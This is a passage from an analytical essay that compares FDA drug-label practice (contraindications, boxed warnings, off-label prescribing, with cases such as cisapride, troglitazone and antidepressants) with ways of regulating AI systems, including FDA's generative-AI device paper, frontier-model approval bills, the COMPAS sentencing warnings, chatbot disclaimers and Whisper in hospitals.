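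The Chamber is more persuasive on the grid itself. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place similar devices in different positions. It also fears that a small change in classification could greatly change the evidence required, which would encourage companies to design products around the boundary. Finally, it argues that a patient-facing tool is not necessarily riskier than one for professionals, since information to discuss at a future appointment is very different from advice to change a medicine now. Wilson Sonsini notes that FDA does not intend the grid to determine a device's legal class or to bind the agency to particular evidence requirements. This partly answers the worry about sharp boundaries, but it leaves companies without the criteria they want. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative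 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) observes that FDA has not specified what evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid fits the three existing risk classes for devices.

The American Medical Association (AMA) supports oversight in proportion to risk but opposes giving AI the status of a clinician. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI". A resolution submitted to the AMA in March 2026 called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, AMA policy requires clinical AI to work within a physician-led team, at the treating physician's direction, and to have auditable data on safety and efficacy.

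The AMA has a professional interest in this position, but it also identifies a real difference between passing a test and holding a licence. A medical board can question a doctor about a death, order retraining or end a career, and the doctor has strong personal reasons to avoid all of these. A model can't be deterred in this way, so any sanction has to apply to a company. FDA's paper is compatible with most of what the AMA wants, since a device can pass a competency assessment and still work only under a physician's direction. The paper and the AMA's position would conflict over a fully autonomous device, which FDA includes on its grid.

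A device that diagnoses and prescribes on its own would also blur the division between FDA's control of products and the states' control of clinicians. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. FDA expressly leaves open whether its current powers cover its ideas. Lenz thinks testing before sale fits existing procedures, but controls after sale may need new authority. If so, FDA could already relax its requirements before sale but might lack the power to enforce the monitoring meant to compensate.

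Lenz also doubts that the competency approach is new. Device companies already have to verify that a product meets its specification and validate that it meets users' needs, and benchmarking and clinical confirmation are much the same activities under other names. Writing the specification for a device whose outputs vary is harder, and the paper does not explain how to do it. The medical technology lobby AdvaMed made a related argument after FDA's first meeting on generative AI. It considered existing powers sufficient, whereas the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

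Formal rules may be some way off. Covington points out that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued the main guidance documents only years later. Even once formal rules for devices exist, they would not cover most of the chatbots people consult about their health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that these commercial products, which FDA does not currently oversee, are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

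### Approving a whole model

Some proposals for regulating the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, borrow from FDA but change what the regulator approves. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively on FDA, and Carson Ezell examined these proposals in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum amount of experimentation and the government grants or refuses a licence based partly on the results. They argue that simply copying this system would work poorly for frontier AI.

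An AI product is harder to define than a drug. A drug is a fixed substance in a fixed dose, while a developer can update a model, connect it to other software or release several variants of it. Harms are also harder to specify beforehand. Carpenter and Ezell describe deep uncertainty, in which nobody can confidently list the possible outcomes or attach probabilities to them. The rule of three does not help in that situation, because testers must know what counts as a failure before they can count failures. Drug trials face a milder form of this problem, because unexpected side effects mostly appear in the people taking the drug, where investigators are watching for them.

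An AI model can harm people who never used it, so a trial that measures outcomes among users may miss that harm. Responsibility may also be divided among the companies that train a model, adapt it and release it to the public, whereas a drug application usually has a single sponsor that controls the product and its manufacture. Carpenter and Ezell expect that better evaluation methods, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could overcome some of these difficulties.

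Members of the US Congress have since proposed bills that would apply a form of approval to frontier models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and two other major proposals would also let the government block dangerous models. None of the three was law in early December 2026. Under these bills, a regulator would judge the model as a whole, mainly for danger, without requiring proof that it does any particular job well. A developer could therefore obtain approval without establishing any use to list under "Indications". In this respect the bills are closer to the 1938 drug law, which required proof only of safety, than to the 1962 law.

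## Whether contraindications and warnings change behaviour

Evidence that a product works for one purpose does little to protect people who use it for another. For most drugs, FDA relies mainly on the text it requires on the label to prevent unsuitable use. Researchers have compared prescriptions before and after many changes to that text, and in some of the best-known cases doctors' prescribing changed little.

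### Which AI bans would count as contraindications

A drug label may list a contraindication only if the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit and the hazard is known. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore bars a company from listing an allergy unless patients have shown an allergy to that drug. Continuing a drug after a dangerous reaction to it can also be a contraindication.

The pregnancy rules for older drugs show how the test works. When there is evidence that a drug harms the fetus, the company describes the harm under Warnings if a pregnant woman with a serious disease may have no safer treatment. If safer treatments exist, pregnancy can become a contraindication. The classification therefore depends partly on the alternatives, even when the hazard is the same. Fetal abnormalities in animals can be enough evidence.

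Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to develop weapons with their models. For a biological weapon, the risk clearly outweighs any benefit, but whether the hazard is known is less clear. The ban would qualify as a contraindication if laboratory tests showed that a model gave novices real help and a regulator accepted those tests as FDA accepts animal studies. It probably would not qualify if the regulator counted only past attacks, which would be a good reason not to copy the drug rule here. A drug regulator can often wait for evidence because a new hazard tends to injure a few patients at first, whereas a weapon could kill thousands the first time someone used it.

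Anthropic's ban on recommending whom to sentence or release fails the other half of the test. The hazards are known, because courts have recorded specific doubts about software that predicts reoffending. But in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider such predictions if they also received written warnings, which makes it hard to argue that the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. On a drug label, the ban would be a warning. The case for a contraindication is stronger if the software is a general chatbot and the court already has a purpose-built tool, because someone has at least tested that tool for the job.

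Anthropic also forbids customers to use its models to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Whether this ban would qualify as a contraindication depends on how accurate the model is. If studies showed that the model read job applicants' emotions from their faces no better than chance, employers would gain nothing from using it, and any harm would outweigh the benefit. Anthropic cites no such studies, so for now the ban would not meet the requirement that the hazard be known.

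Ghassemi's billing model is a better candidate than any of the three. Its developer knows that it under-recognises certain conditions. This defect matters in an identifiable situation, when the model is used to decide which patients with those conditions see a specialist, and a doctor can make that decision instead.

### The cisapride case

Janssen sold cisapride in the United States from 1993 for night-time heartburn caused by acid reflux. In some patients the drug lengthened the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and reset with each beat. A long QT interval can set off torsades de pointes, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm. Certain antibiotics and antifungals raised the risk by slowing the body's breakdown of cisapride. Heart disease and some other conditions also raised it.

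*Postmarketing reports of QT prolongation and ventricular arrhythmia in association with cisapride* (Wysowski, Corken and colleagues, 2001) covers 341 patients reported to FDA from 1993 to 1999, including 117 with a prolonged QT interval, 107 with torsades de pointes and 25 with cardiac arrest. Eighty died. Most of the patients had a risk factor such as an interacting drug or another illness, but some had none. In a few cases the problem went away when the patient stopped taking cisapride and came back when they started again, which is good evidence that the drug was responsible.

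Janssen changed the label and wrote to doctors in February and October 1995, mainly about the interacting drugs. In June 1998 the FDA declared cisapride contraindicated for anyone who took an interacting drug or had a disease that made these arrhythmias more likely. The expanded boxed warning listed these contraindications, and Janssen sent health professionals another letter.

Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, checked whether this worked. They used records from two managed care organisations and a state Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The records covered 24,840 people who received cisapride in the year before the change and 22,459 in the year after, with some people in both groups. For each person, they looked for an interacting drug or a disease on the new list.

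Before the change, cisapride was contraindicated for 26, 30 and 60 per cent of users at the three sites. Afterwards the figures were 24, 28 and 58 per cent. The researchers found only minor reductions even among people who started cisapride after the warning, so doctors were still writing new prescriptions for patients with contraindications, not just renewing old ones.

In early 2000 the FDA told doctors to reserve cisapride for the worst cases and to run an electrocardiogram before prescribing it (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*). In March, Janssen announced that it would end ordinary sales in July and supply the drug only to patients who met strict criteria (Pharmaceutical Online, 2000, *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride*). Restricting supply is a stronger tool than a warning, but it also took easy access away from patients who had no risk factors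 and for whom cisapride may have been a reasonable choice. They lost that access partly because the label had not kept the drug from patients with risk factors.

### Why other studies of cisapride found an effect

Other researchers who studied the same warnings reached more favourable conclusions. In *Impact of cisapride label changes on codispensing of contraindicated medications*, Guo, Curkendall and colleagues (2003) analysed insurance claims for 38,757 American patients using an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and tests whether later figures depart from it. In an earlier analysis of the same patients, *Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs*, Guo, Jones and colleagues (2000) used a different statistical model that adjusted for the season, since doctors prescribe more antibiotics in winter.

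De Bruin, Panneman and colleagues (2002), in *Use of Cisapride with Contraindicated Drugs in the Netherlands*, followed 30,051 Dutch patients and counted the days on which those patients took cisapride together with an interacting drug. They compared this count with the number expected if cisapride users took those drugs as often as other people of the same age and sex.

| Study | Measure | Result |
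|---|---|---|
| Smalley and colleagues | Share of users with any contraindication, whether a drug or a disease | Down about 2 percentage points at each site after June 1998 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2003 | Share of cisapride dispensings that overlapped with an interacting drug | Down about 1 percentage point after June 1998; no significant effect in 1995 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2000 | Share of prescriptions that overlapped with an interacting drug | Down 15 per cent after October 1995, then a further 30 per cent after June 1998 |
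| De Bruin and colleagues | Days of combined use per 10,000 days on cisapride | Up from 40 in 1994 to 63 in 1998 |
| De Bruin and colleagues | The same figure divided by the expected number | Down from 0.85 to 0.55 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the results are presented. Only about 3.6 per cent of cisapride dispensings overlapped with an interacting drug, so a fall of one percentage point is a fall of more than a quarter. The two American time-series results for 1998 are therefore nearly the same, although one sounds much larger than the other. The two analyses do conflict over October 1995, where the conclusion depends on the statistical model.

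The results for 1998 are also compatible with those of Smalley and colleagues, who counted diseases as well as drugs. In an invented example, 26 of 100 cisapride users should not take it, 22 because of an illness and 4 because of another medicine. If a warning halves the number with an interacting medicine but does nothing about the illnesses, the total at risk falls only from 26 to 24. This pattern is plausible because a pharmacist's computer can easily compare two prescriptions, but it can detect heart disease only if someone has recorded the diagnosis.

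In the Netherlands, the number of risky days rose because doctors had begun to use clarithromycin, one of the interacting antibiotics, against a stomach bacterium that often affects patients who take heartburn drugs. Courses of this treatment rose from 2,000 in 1995 to 22,000 in 1998. De Bruin and colleagues would have expected 115 days of combined use per 10,000 in 1998 without any warnings, but the actual figure was 63. A regulator needs both the comparison with the expected number, which better measures what the warnings achieved, and the count of risky days, which better measures how much danger patients were in. The Dutch count may overstate the danger, however, since some patients probably stopped taking cisapride during the antibiotic course.

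The Dutch warnings worked better for some drugs than for others. By 1998 cisapride users took the antifungal ketoconazole at less than a fifth of the expected rate, but they took fluconazole, a related antifungal, about 1.6 times as often as expected. Some doctors may have switched patients from a drug with an early warning to one with a later warning.

Janssen, which had an interest in showing that warnings worked, funded the Dutch study and employed one of the researchers behind the American analysis of 2000. But the difference in measures is enough to explain the results without assuming bias. It is less certain that the label itself caused the fall in 1998, because press coverage and direct contact with suppliers of pharmacy information came at the same time.

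The 2000 analysis by Guo and colleagues suggests that a warning is most likely to help at the pharmacy. The same doctor had prescribed both drugs in only 51 per cent of the overlapping cases, but the same pharmacy had dispensed both in 97 per cent. Many of the doctors may not have known about the other prescription, whereas the pharmacy usually had the information it needed to stop the combination.

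### Troglitazone and instructions to keep testing

FDA asked doctors to avoid certain uses of cisapride, but for troglitazone, a diabetes drug that could damage the liver, it asked them to test patients' blood repeatedly. Between late 1997 and 1999, it raised the recommended number of tests in the first year of treatment from six to eight and then to twelve. *More Evidence that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulatory Actions Fail* (2001), published in Worst Pills, Best Pills News by a consumer group that had campaigned against the drug, reports the findings of a study published in *JAMA*.

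Before the FDA required any tests, 15 per cent of patients had one before starting troglitazone. After four rounds of changes, 44.6 per cent did. Testing declined as treatment continued. In the final period, about a third of patients had a test after one month of treatment and 13 per cent had one after five months. Fewer than 5 per cent received all the required tests. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in March 2000.

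Full compliance is a strict standard, because a doctor with a 78 per cent chance of remembering each of twelve tests, independently of the others, will complete all twelve for only about 5 per cent of patients (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the monthly figures show that doctors were far below 78 per cent. The warning had its largest effect at the start of treatment, when the doctor was already making a decision. It had less effect when testing depended on the doctor remembering a routine task for a patient who felt well.

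AI developers rely heavily on instructions like those for troglitazone. A rule that a qualified person must review every loan refusal or diagnosis requires someone to repeat the same check hundreds of times, usually on correct outputs. The troglitazone figures give reason to doubt that people will keep doing this unless a system blocks the next step until the check is done.

### What reviews of FDA warnings found

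The cisapride and troglitazone cases may be famous because they went badly, so a wider sample is useful. Gaffney (2012), in *Study*, reported on a review by Dusetzina and colleagues of 49 studies published between 1990 and 2010. The review found that some FDA warnings had strong and immediate effects, but many had a delayed effect or none. When FDA advised closer monitoring, doctors generally prescribed less of the drug, and any increase in monitoring was modest and brief. Warnings aimed at one group of patients often affected others as well.

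Many of these studies compare prescriptions before and after a warning without allowing for trends already under way. According to *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a later British drug warning, such designs may overestimate a warning's effect, and stronger designs tend to find smaller or more mixed results.

A fall in prescribing may itself do harm. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* examined varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after FDA issued safety warnings about it. Use fell by 38 per cent in Medicaid. It also fell in the US veterans' health system, where the researchers thought the change might have harmed public health because smoking is so dangerous. They could not separate the effect of FDA's warnings from that of the veterans' system's own guidance.

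### The dispute over antidepressant warnings

The most serious allegation of this kind concerns antidepressants. In 2003 the FDA warned that these drugs might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. It added a boxed warning for patients under 18 in 2005 and extended it to young adults in 2007. The agency wanted doctors to keep treating these patients but watch them more closely.

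Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and kept the 11 whose designs best guarded against bias. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely for suicidal thoughts, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people made fewer visits for depression, received fewer diagnoses and took fewer antidepressants. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which researchers use as a rough measure of suicide attempts, then rose, as did suicide deaths. The reviewers concluded that FDA should reconsider the warnings.

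Khan and colleagues went further in *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (Regulation, 2026), estimating 2,365 excess deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults. Marc Stone, Andrew Mosholder and Tarek Hammad replied in the same magazine with *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (2026). Stone and Hammad had worked on the analyses behind the warning, so they were defending their own work, but they had strong evidence of the risk. In trials in children, suicidal thinking or behaviour was about twice as common with an antidepressant as with a placebo. In trials involving 99,231 adults, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times higher for those under 25 who took the drug, and the risk fell steadily with age.

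They also argue that the timing is wrong. Prescribing to young people fell by 20 per cent between early 2005 and the end of 2007, and suicide rates also fell, by 46 per cent among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 13 per cent among boys aged 15 to 19. The steep rise in suicide rates among girls began around 2013, after prescribing had recovered. It is also unclear whether the boxed warning caused the drop in prescribing, because several popular antidepressants lost their patents at about that time and manufacturers cut promotional spending by some 35 per cent.

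In *Barriers to Care Remain* (Regulation, 2026), Khan and colleagues accept that a causal link is hard to establish. They suggest that the effect came late because regulatory changes take time and pharmacies had old stock to use up. This is unconvincing, because they blame the deaths on a fall in prescribing, which came early. Their complaint that independent researchers could not get the original trial data is fairer. They want FDA to move the warning out of the box and into Warnings and Precautions, as in Europe. The main text there advises against using most of these drugs in under-18s but allows it when a patient needs treatment.

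The warning has therefore not been shown to have caused the deaths. There is better evidence that it failed to increase monitoring, although this comes from a single study, and the finding fits the wider pattern that Dusetzina and colleagues found. Regulators still use this approach. In October 2026 the UK drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), announced a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts for the leaflets inside antidepressant packs. It also expects manufacturers to add a card telling patients how to get help (MHRA, 2026). This puts the warning closer to the person who would notice the symptoms, and it may work better than reminding a doctor who sees the patient once a month.

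### Too many warnings

One explanation for weak effects is that doctors see too many warnings to take each one seriously. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) extracted the side effects from more than 5,600 American drug labels and found an average of about 70 per label, with 525 on one of them. Companies have a reason to keep adding side effects, since a missing one can lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary one does them little harm.

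Computer alerts are a more direct test of how people respond to frequent warnings. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of systems that warn doctors as they enter a prescription, and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of the safety alerts. Often they were right to, because the alert was trivial or they already knew about the problem. But a doctor who correctly dismisses nine alerts is likely to look less carefully at the tenth. The evidence on long labels is less direct, because neither review compared how doctors prescribe with a long label and with a short one.

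FDA's refusal to let companies list theoretical hazards as contraindications makes sense in this light, as does the half-page summary it added to labels in 2006. System cards for large AI models have no such limits and can run to hundreds of pages. A hospital that wants to know whether a model gets children's doses wrong may have to search through tests of its chemistry knowledge and its behaviour as a coding agent.

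### Written warnings about a risk score

The closest legal experiment with warnings on AI began in Wisconsin, where Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge but ruled that the score alone may not determine a sentence and that judges must receive written warnings about its shortcomings (EPIC, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks*, 2016).

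The court specified what judges should learn:

- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside it can see how the program weighs each factor.
- The score describes groups of similar offenders and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies had raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates offenders from minorities as high risk.
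- Its makers designed it to help prison and probation officials decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges decide sentences.

This resembles the warnings section of a drug label, and the last item amounts to a notice that the court was allowing an off-label use. Danielle Citron, a law professor whom EPIC quotes, doubted that it would help much, because people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a fault.

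Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and gave them fifty real cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to reoffend, said how confident they were, and decided whether to grant bail.

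The warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who later reoffended. Engel and Grgić-Hlača got essentially the same results when they rewrote the warnings in plain language, and when they added that the program's predictions were not very accurate.

A warning can change people's estimates without changing their decisions, because a decision changes only if the estimate crosses a threshold. For example, someone who refuses bail whenever the risk seems higher than 50 per cent will still refuse it if a warning lowers their estimate from 70 to 60 per cent. The court's warnings were also too general to improve accuracy. They gave reasons to distrust COMPAS scores as a whole but no way to tell which scores were wrong, so a reader could only discount all of them or none.

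The experiment is a limited test of Loomis because the participants were not judges, and they decided on bail in written cases instead of sentencing a person in front of them. A judge who uses the scores every week might give the warnings more weight, or might stop reading them.

### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

Chatbots can include a warning in every answer, such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor. Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 500 medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025, and showed image-reading models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to just under 1 per cent in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to about 1 per cent for the images.

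A drug company can't remove a warning from its label without the FDA's consent, but no outside body had to agree before these disclaimers disappeared. Users may have lost little, because the same disclaimer under every answer, whether about a cold or a stroke, doesn't help them tell which answers to doubt.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared a general disclaimer with other ways of making people more careful. Their 400 participants first answered a logic or estimation question alone, then saw a language model's advice and could change their answer. Some saw a standing disclaimer about relying on the model, and others saw the uncertain parts of the advice highlighted. These measures made people less likely to follow bad advice but generally no better at telling good advice from bad, because some also rejected correct advice. The FDA's warnings about varenicline may have had a similar effect,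 if they discouraged smokers whom the drug would have helped.

Warnings tied to a particular answer look more promising. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. An impersonal phrase, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

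A warning of this kind, like the pharmacy check that could have stopped most of the dangerous cisapride combinations, reaches someone as they make a decision and concerns the case in front of them. But a pharmacy's computer works from a list of interactions that researchers have confirmed, while a chatbot has to estimate its own reliability. If it expresses doubt about its correct answers instead of its incorrect ones, its users will be worse off than with no warning.

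## How common and how harmful use outside the label is

Doctors who prescribe off-label are usually not ignoring a warning. Researchers have measured how common off-label prescribing is and, less often, how patients fare. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, but there is some evidence on a transcription model in hospitals, facial recognition in policing, and chatbots that people ask about their health.

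### How often doctors prescribe off-label

The most widely quoted figure comes from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006). The researchers took the diagnoses that US doctors recorded for 160 common drugs in a 2001 survey and compared them with the drugs' labels. About 21 per cent of uses were off-label, an estimated 150 million that year, and 73 per cent of these had little or no scientific support. Roughly 15 per cent of all uses therefore had neither FDA approval nor good evidence. The off-label rate was far higher for some drugs, reaching 83 per cent for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug.

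That survey is now 25 years old and covered no chemotherapy. Conti and colleagues studied how 570 oncologists prescribed ten patented cancer drugs, according to HealthDay's *Novel chemotherapies more often used on than off label*. Thirty per cent of use was off-label, but nearly half of that followed a leading set of expert guidelines. Other cancer figures are higher. *Advancing perspectives on the off-label use of anticancer drugs* cites a rate of 55.4 per cent among American women with breast cancer, and an Australian study in which 85 per cent of cancer patients received at least one drug that regulators had not fully assessed for such use.

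The Australian figure is so high partly because it counts patients rather than prescriptions. If each prescription has a 21 per cent chance of being off-label, independently of the others, a patient who takes five drugs has a 69 per cent chance of receiving at least one off-label (1 − 0.79⁵ ≈ 0.69).

Rates for children vary even more. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Off-label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization*, combined 45 studies of children in hospital and found that 56 per cent of prescriptions were off-label or for unlicensed drugs. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of studies from 2012 to 2022, found rates from 3.3 per cent outside hospitals in Italy to 94 per cent in an Irish intensive-care unit for newborns. In US doctors' offices, Hoon and colleagues found off-label orders at 18.5 per cent of children's visits between 2006 and 2015, according to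 Healio's *In ambulatory care, 75% of pediatric off-label drugs used for unapproved conditions* (2019). They counted only drugs that act throughout the body, which excludes most creams and eye drops.

Off-label use also starts early. Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite (2021), in *Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size*, studied claims to a large US insurer for drugs approved since 1995. About six months after a drug's approval, its original indications accounted for 57 per cent of prescriptions. The researchers call the remaining 43 per cent an upper bound on off-label use, because the FDA had already approved further uses for a few of the drugs. New drugs also have the fewest indications they will ever have, and about 15 per cent of those in the sample were chemotherapies, which doctors often use off-label.

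### Why the label falls behind

Gaps in trials explain some of this, especially for newborns and pregnant women, whom researchers have historically kept out of trials for fear of harming them. But three-quarters of the off-label orders that Hoon and colleagues found in doctors' offices were for a condition not on the drug's label, so testing the approved uses in children would not have made those orders on-label.

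Doctors also assume that similar drugs work alike. The antidepressant escitalopram has FDA approval for generalised anxiety disorder, but the chemically similar citalopram does not. Vijay, Becker and Ross (2018), in *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs*, use this pair to show that some off-label prescribing may be justifiable. To avoid overcounting, they restricted their sample of visits to psychiatric practices, and found that 12.9 per cent of those visits led to an off-label prescription.

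Money is the larger cause, although a company does gain from a new indication while its patent lasts. In a later version of their paper, titled *The Market-Expanding Role of Regulatory Approval in Medicine*, Berger and colleagues found that FDA approval of a further use raised prescribing for the newly approved disease by 25 per cent within a year. In the earlier version, they found that doctors had not been steadily moving towards the new use before approval, and that registering a trial had no large effect. Doctors may therefore respond more to an added indication than to many of FDA's warnings, although approval also lets a company advertise the use. Even so, only 21 per cent of the drugs gained another indication within five years.

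Once a drug's patent expires, any manufacturer can sell the drug, so a company that pays for new trials shares the reward with its competitors. *On-Label or Off-Label?* (Verbaanderd, Rooman and colleagues, 2020) describes the result in Europe. About 70 drugs for other illnesses were in late-stage trials against cancer, and more than 95 per cent of those trials had non-commercial sponsors. Such sponsors seldom have the expertise or money to apply for approval, which in 2019 could cost €291,800 in initial fees alone. European doctors used mitotane for a rare cancer of the adrenal gland from 1959, but regulators authorised that use only in 2004, based on 220 published studies.

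### Trazodone

The FDA approved trazodone in 1981 for depression, but doctors now prescribe it mainly as a sleeping pill. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) uses a 2019 national survey that links each prescription to the patient's diagnosis. Americans filled about 24 million trazodone prescriptions that year, at least 85 per cent of them off-label. Among prescriptions with a single diagnosis, 73.7 per cent were for sleep disorders and only 8.4 per cent for depression. Trazodone was the most common drug for insomnia, ahead of zolpidem, which is approved for it.

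It is still unclear how well trazodone works for sleep. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against it, and the American College of Physicians considers the evidence insufficient, but two systematic reviews concluded that it helps. Falls and confusion in older people are also a concern. However, trazodone is not a controlled substance, unlike several approved sleeping pills, and a prescription costs about $12.

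A good trial could settle much of this. Kadiyala and colleagues put the typical cost of a trial for FDA approval at $19 million, compared with $195 million spent on trazodone for sleep problems in 2019. Even if approval took three trials, they would cost less than a third of that. But no manufacturer has a good reason to pay, because it would lose sales if the trial failed and share the benefit with other makers of generic trazodone if it succeeded. The researchers propose that public bodies or insurers pay instead.

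Because trials are lacking, doctors see only part of the evidence on off-label uses. For *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* (2022), Chansky, Price and colleagues, some of them FDA researchers, interviewed 35 oncologists and 35 primary care doctors. Sixty-three of the 70 prescribed off-label, and about two-thirds of those had never seen data that counted against an off-label use. When the interviewers showed the doctors a favourable study and a summary of an unfavourable one, most said they would be unlikely, or less likely, to prescribe the drug. A vague note that other results "may not support" the conclusion mostly confused them. These are stated intentions from a small sample, but they fit the finding that specific warnings work better than general ones.

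### Whether off-label prescribing causes more harm

To compare the harms of on-label and off-label use, researchers need to know why each patient received a drug, but most prescriptions do not include the reason. For *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, Eguale and colleagues (2016) got this information from an electronic record used by primary care clinics in Quebec, which had space for the reason for treatment and its outcome. They followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009, until each patient stopped the drug or the study ended in 2010.

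The patients had 3,484 adverse drug events. The rate was 19.7 per 10,000 person-months for off-label use and 12.5 for on-label use, where one person-month is one patient taking one drug for a month. The difference is about one extra event for every 116 people who take a drug off-label for a year. After adjusting for other differences between the two kinds of use, the researchers estimated that the risk was 44 per cent higher for off-label use (hazard ratio 1.44, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.30 to 1.60).

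They then split off-label use by strength of evidence and compared each group with on-label use. Uses without strong scientific evidence had a rate of 21.7 events per 10,000 person-months and a hazard ratio of 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72). The hazard ratio for uses with strong evidence was 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38), which was not significantly different from on-label use. The excess harm was therefore concentrated in uses without strong evidence. Eguale and colleagues conclude that well-supported off-label use had the same risk as on-label use, but this slightly overstates the result, because the interval includes a risk up to 38 per cent higher.

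The overall rate of 13.2 also implies that off-label use made up about a tenth of the time patients spent on these drugs and about a seventh of the adverse events. Most of the adverse events came from on-label use because it was far more common.

An observational study cannot establish that prescribing off-label caused the extra events. Doctors may turn to an unproven use because a patient is very ill or has not improved on approved drugs, and such patients may be more likely to react badly to any drug. The researchers could adjust only for what the clinics recorded. Doctors may also watch patients more closely, and record more side effects, when they know they are prescribing off-label. The study did not measure whether the drugs worked, so a higher rate of side effects could still have been worth accepting for some patients.

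Randomised trials have settled a few individual cases. The FDA had approved hormone replacement therapy for symptoms of the menopause, but doctors also prescribed it to prevent heart disease because women who took it seemed healthier in observational studies. A large trial then found that it increased heart disease and breast cancer. Another trial found that low-dose aspirin, which many healthy older people took to prevent heart disease, raised their risk of major bleeding without a net benefit. Both uses had a plausible rationale, and millions of people had adopted them before anyone tested them properly.

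### What patients gain

Some off-label uses turn out well, and patients would have lost years of treatment by waiting for a label. ESMO's *Robust Evidence Supports Off-label Recommendations in the NCCN Guidelines* reports on an analysis of off-label cancer uses recommended by the NCCN, a leading source of US guidelines. The evidence was generally strong, and many of the uses later gained FDA approval or the support of a randomised trial. Those without such a trial often involved drugs aimed at a known mechanism in rare cancers, where many patients responded and no effective alternative existed. Companies would struggle to recruit enough patients with these cancers for a conventional trial.

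Off-label drugs can work as well as approved ones. Ladanie, Stafford, Hemkens and colleagues (2018) reviewed 153 randomised trials, with 24,592 patients in total, that directly compared an off-label drug with an approved one. The off-label drug did significantly better in six of the 25 pairs of treatments compared, and neither off-label nor approved drugs were consistently better overall. However, researchers are more likely to run trials of off-label uses that already look promising, so this result does not show that the many untested uses work as well.

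Off-label treatment can cost far less than treatment with an approved drug. Eye doctors injected small doses of the cancer drug bevacizumab off-label to treat macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age, at around $50 a dose. Ranibizumab, a drug from the same company that was approved for the disease, cost about $2,000 a dose. A trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health and published in 2011 found that the two drugs preserved sight equally well when given on the same schedule.

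Adding a use to a drug's label can reduce access to the drug. Doctors in Europe had long prescribed chenodeoxycholic acid, an inexpensive gallstone drug, for a rare inherited disease. Verbaanderd and colleagues report that a company obtained approval for that disease in 2017 and raised the price sharply. Several countries then did not reimburse the drug, so patients there had more difficulty getting it, even though its use was better documented.

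### Whisper in hospitals

OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, in 2022. Its model card describes AI researchers as the main intended users and recommends against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where inaccuracies could lead to seriously flawed outcomes. The card does not prohibit such use, and the licence lets anyone download Whisper and build products with it.

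An Associated Press investigation by Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann (2024), *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said*, found that the transcription model Whisper was widely used in medicine. The French company Nabla had built a tool on Whisper that transcribes and summarises consultations. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had handled seven million visits. Nabla said it had adapted the model to medical language and knew that Whisper could invent text. The company deleted the original recordings, for what it called data safety reasons, so a doctor who doubted a transcript could not check it against the audio.

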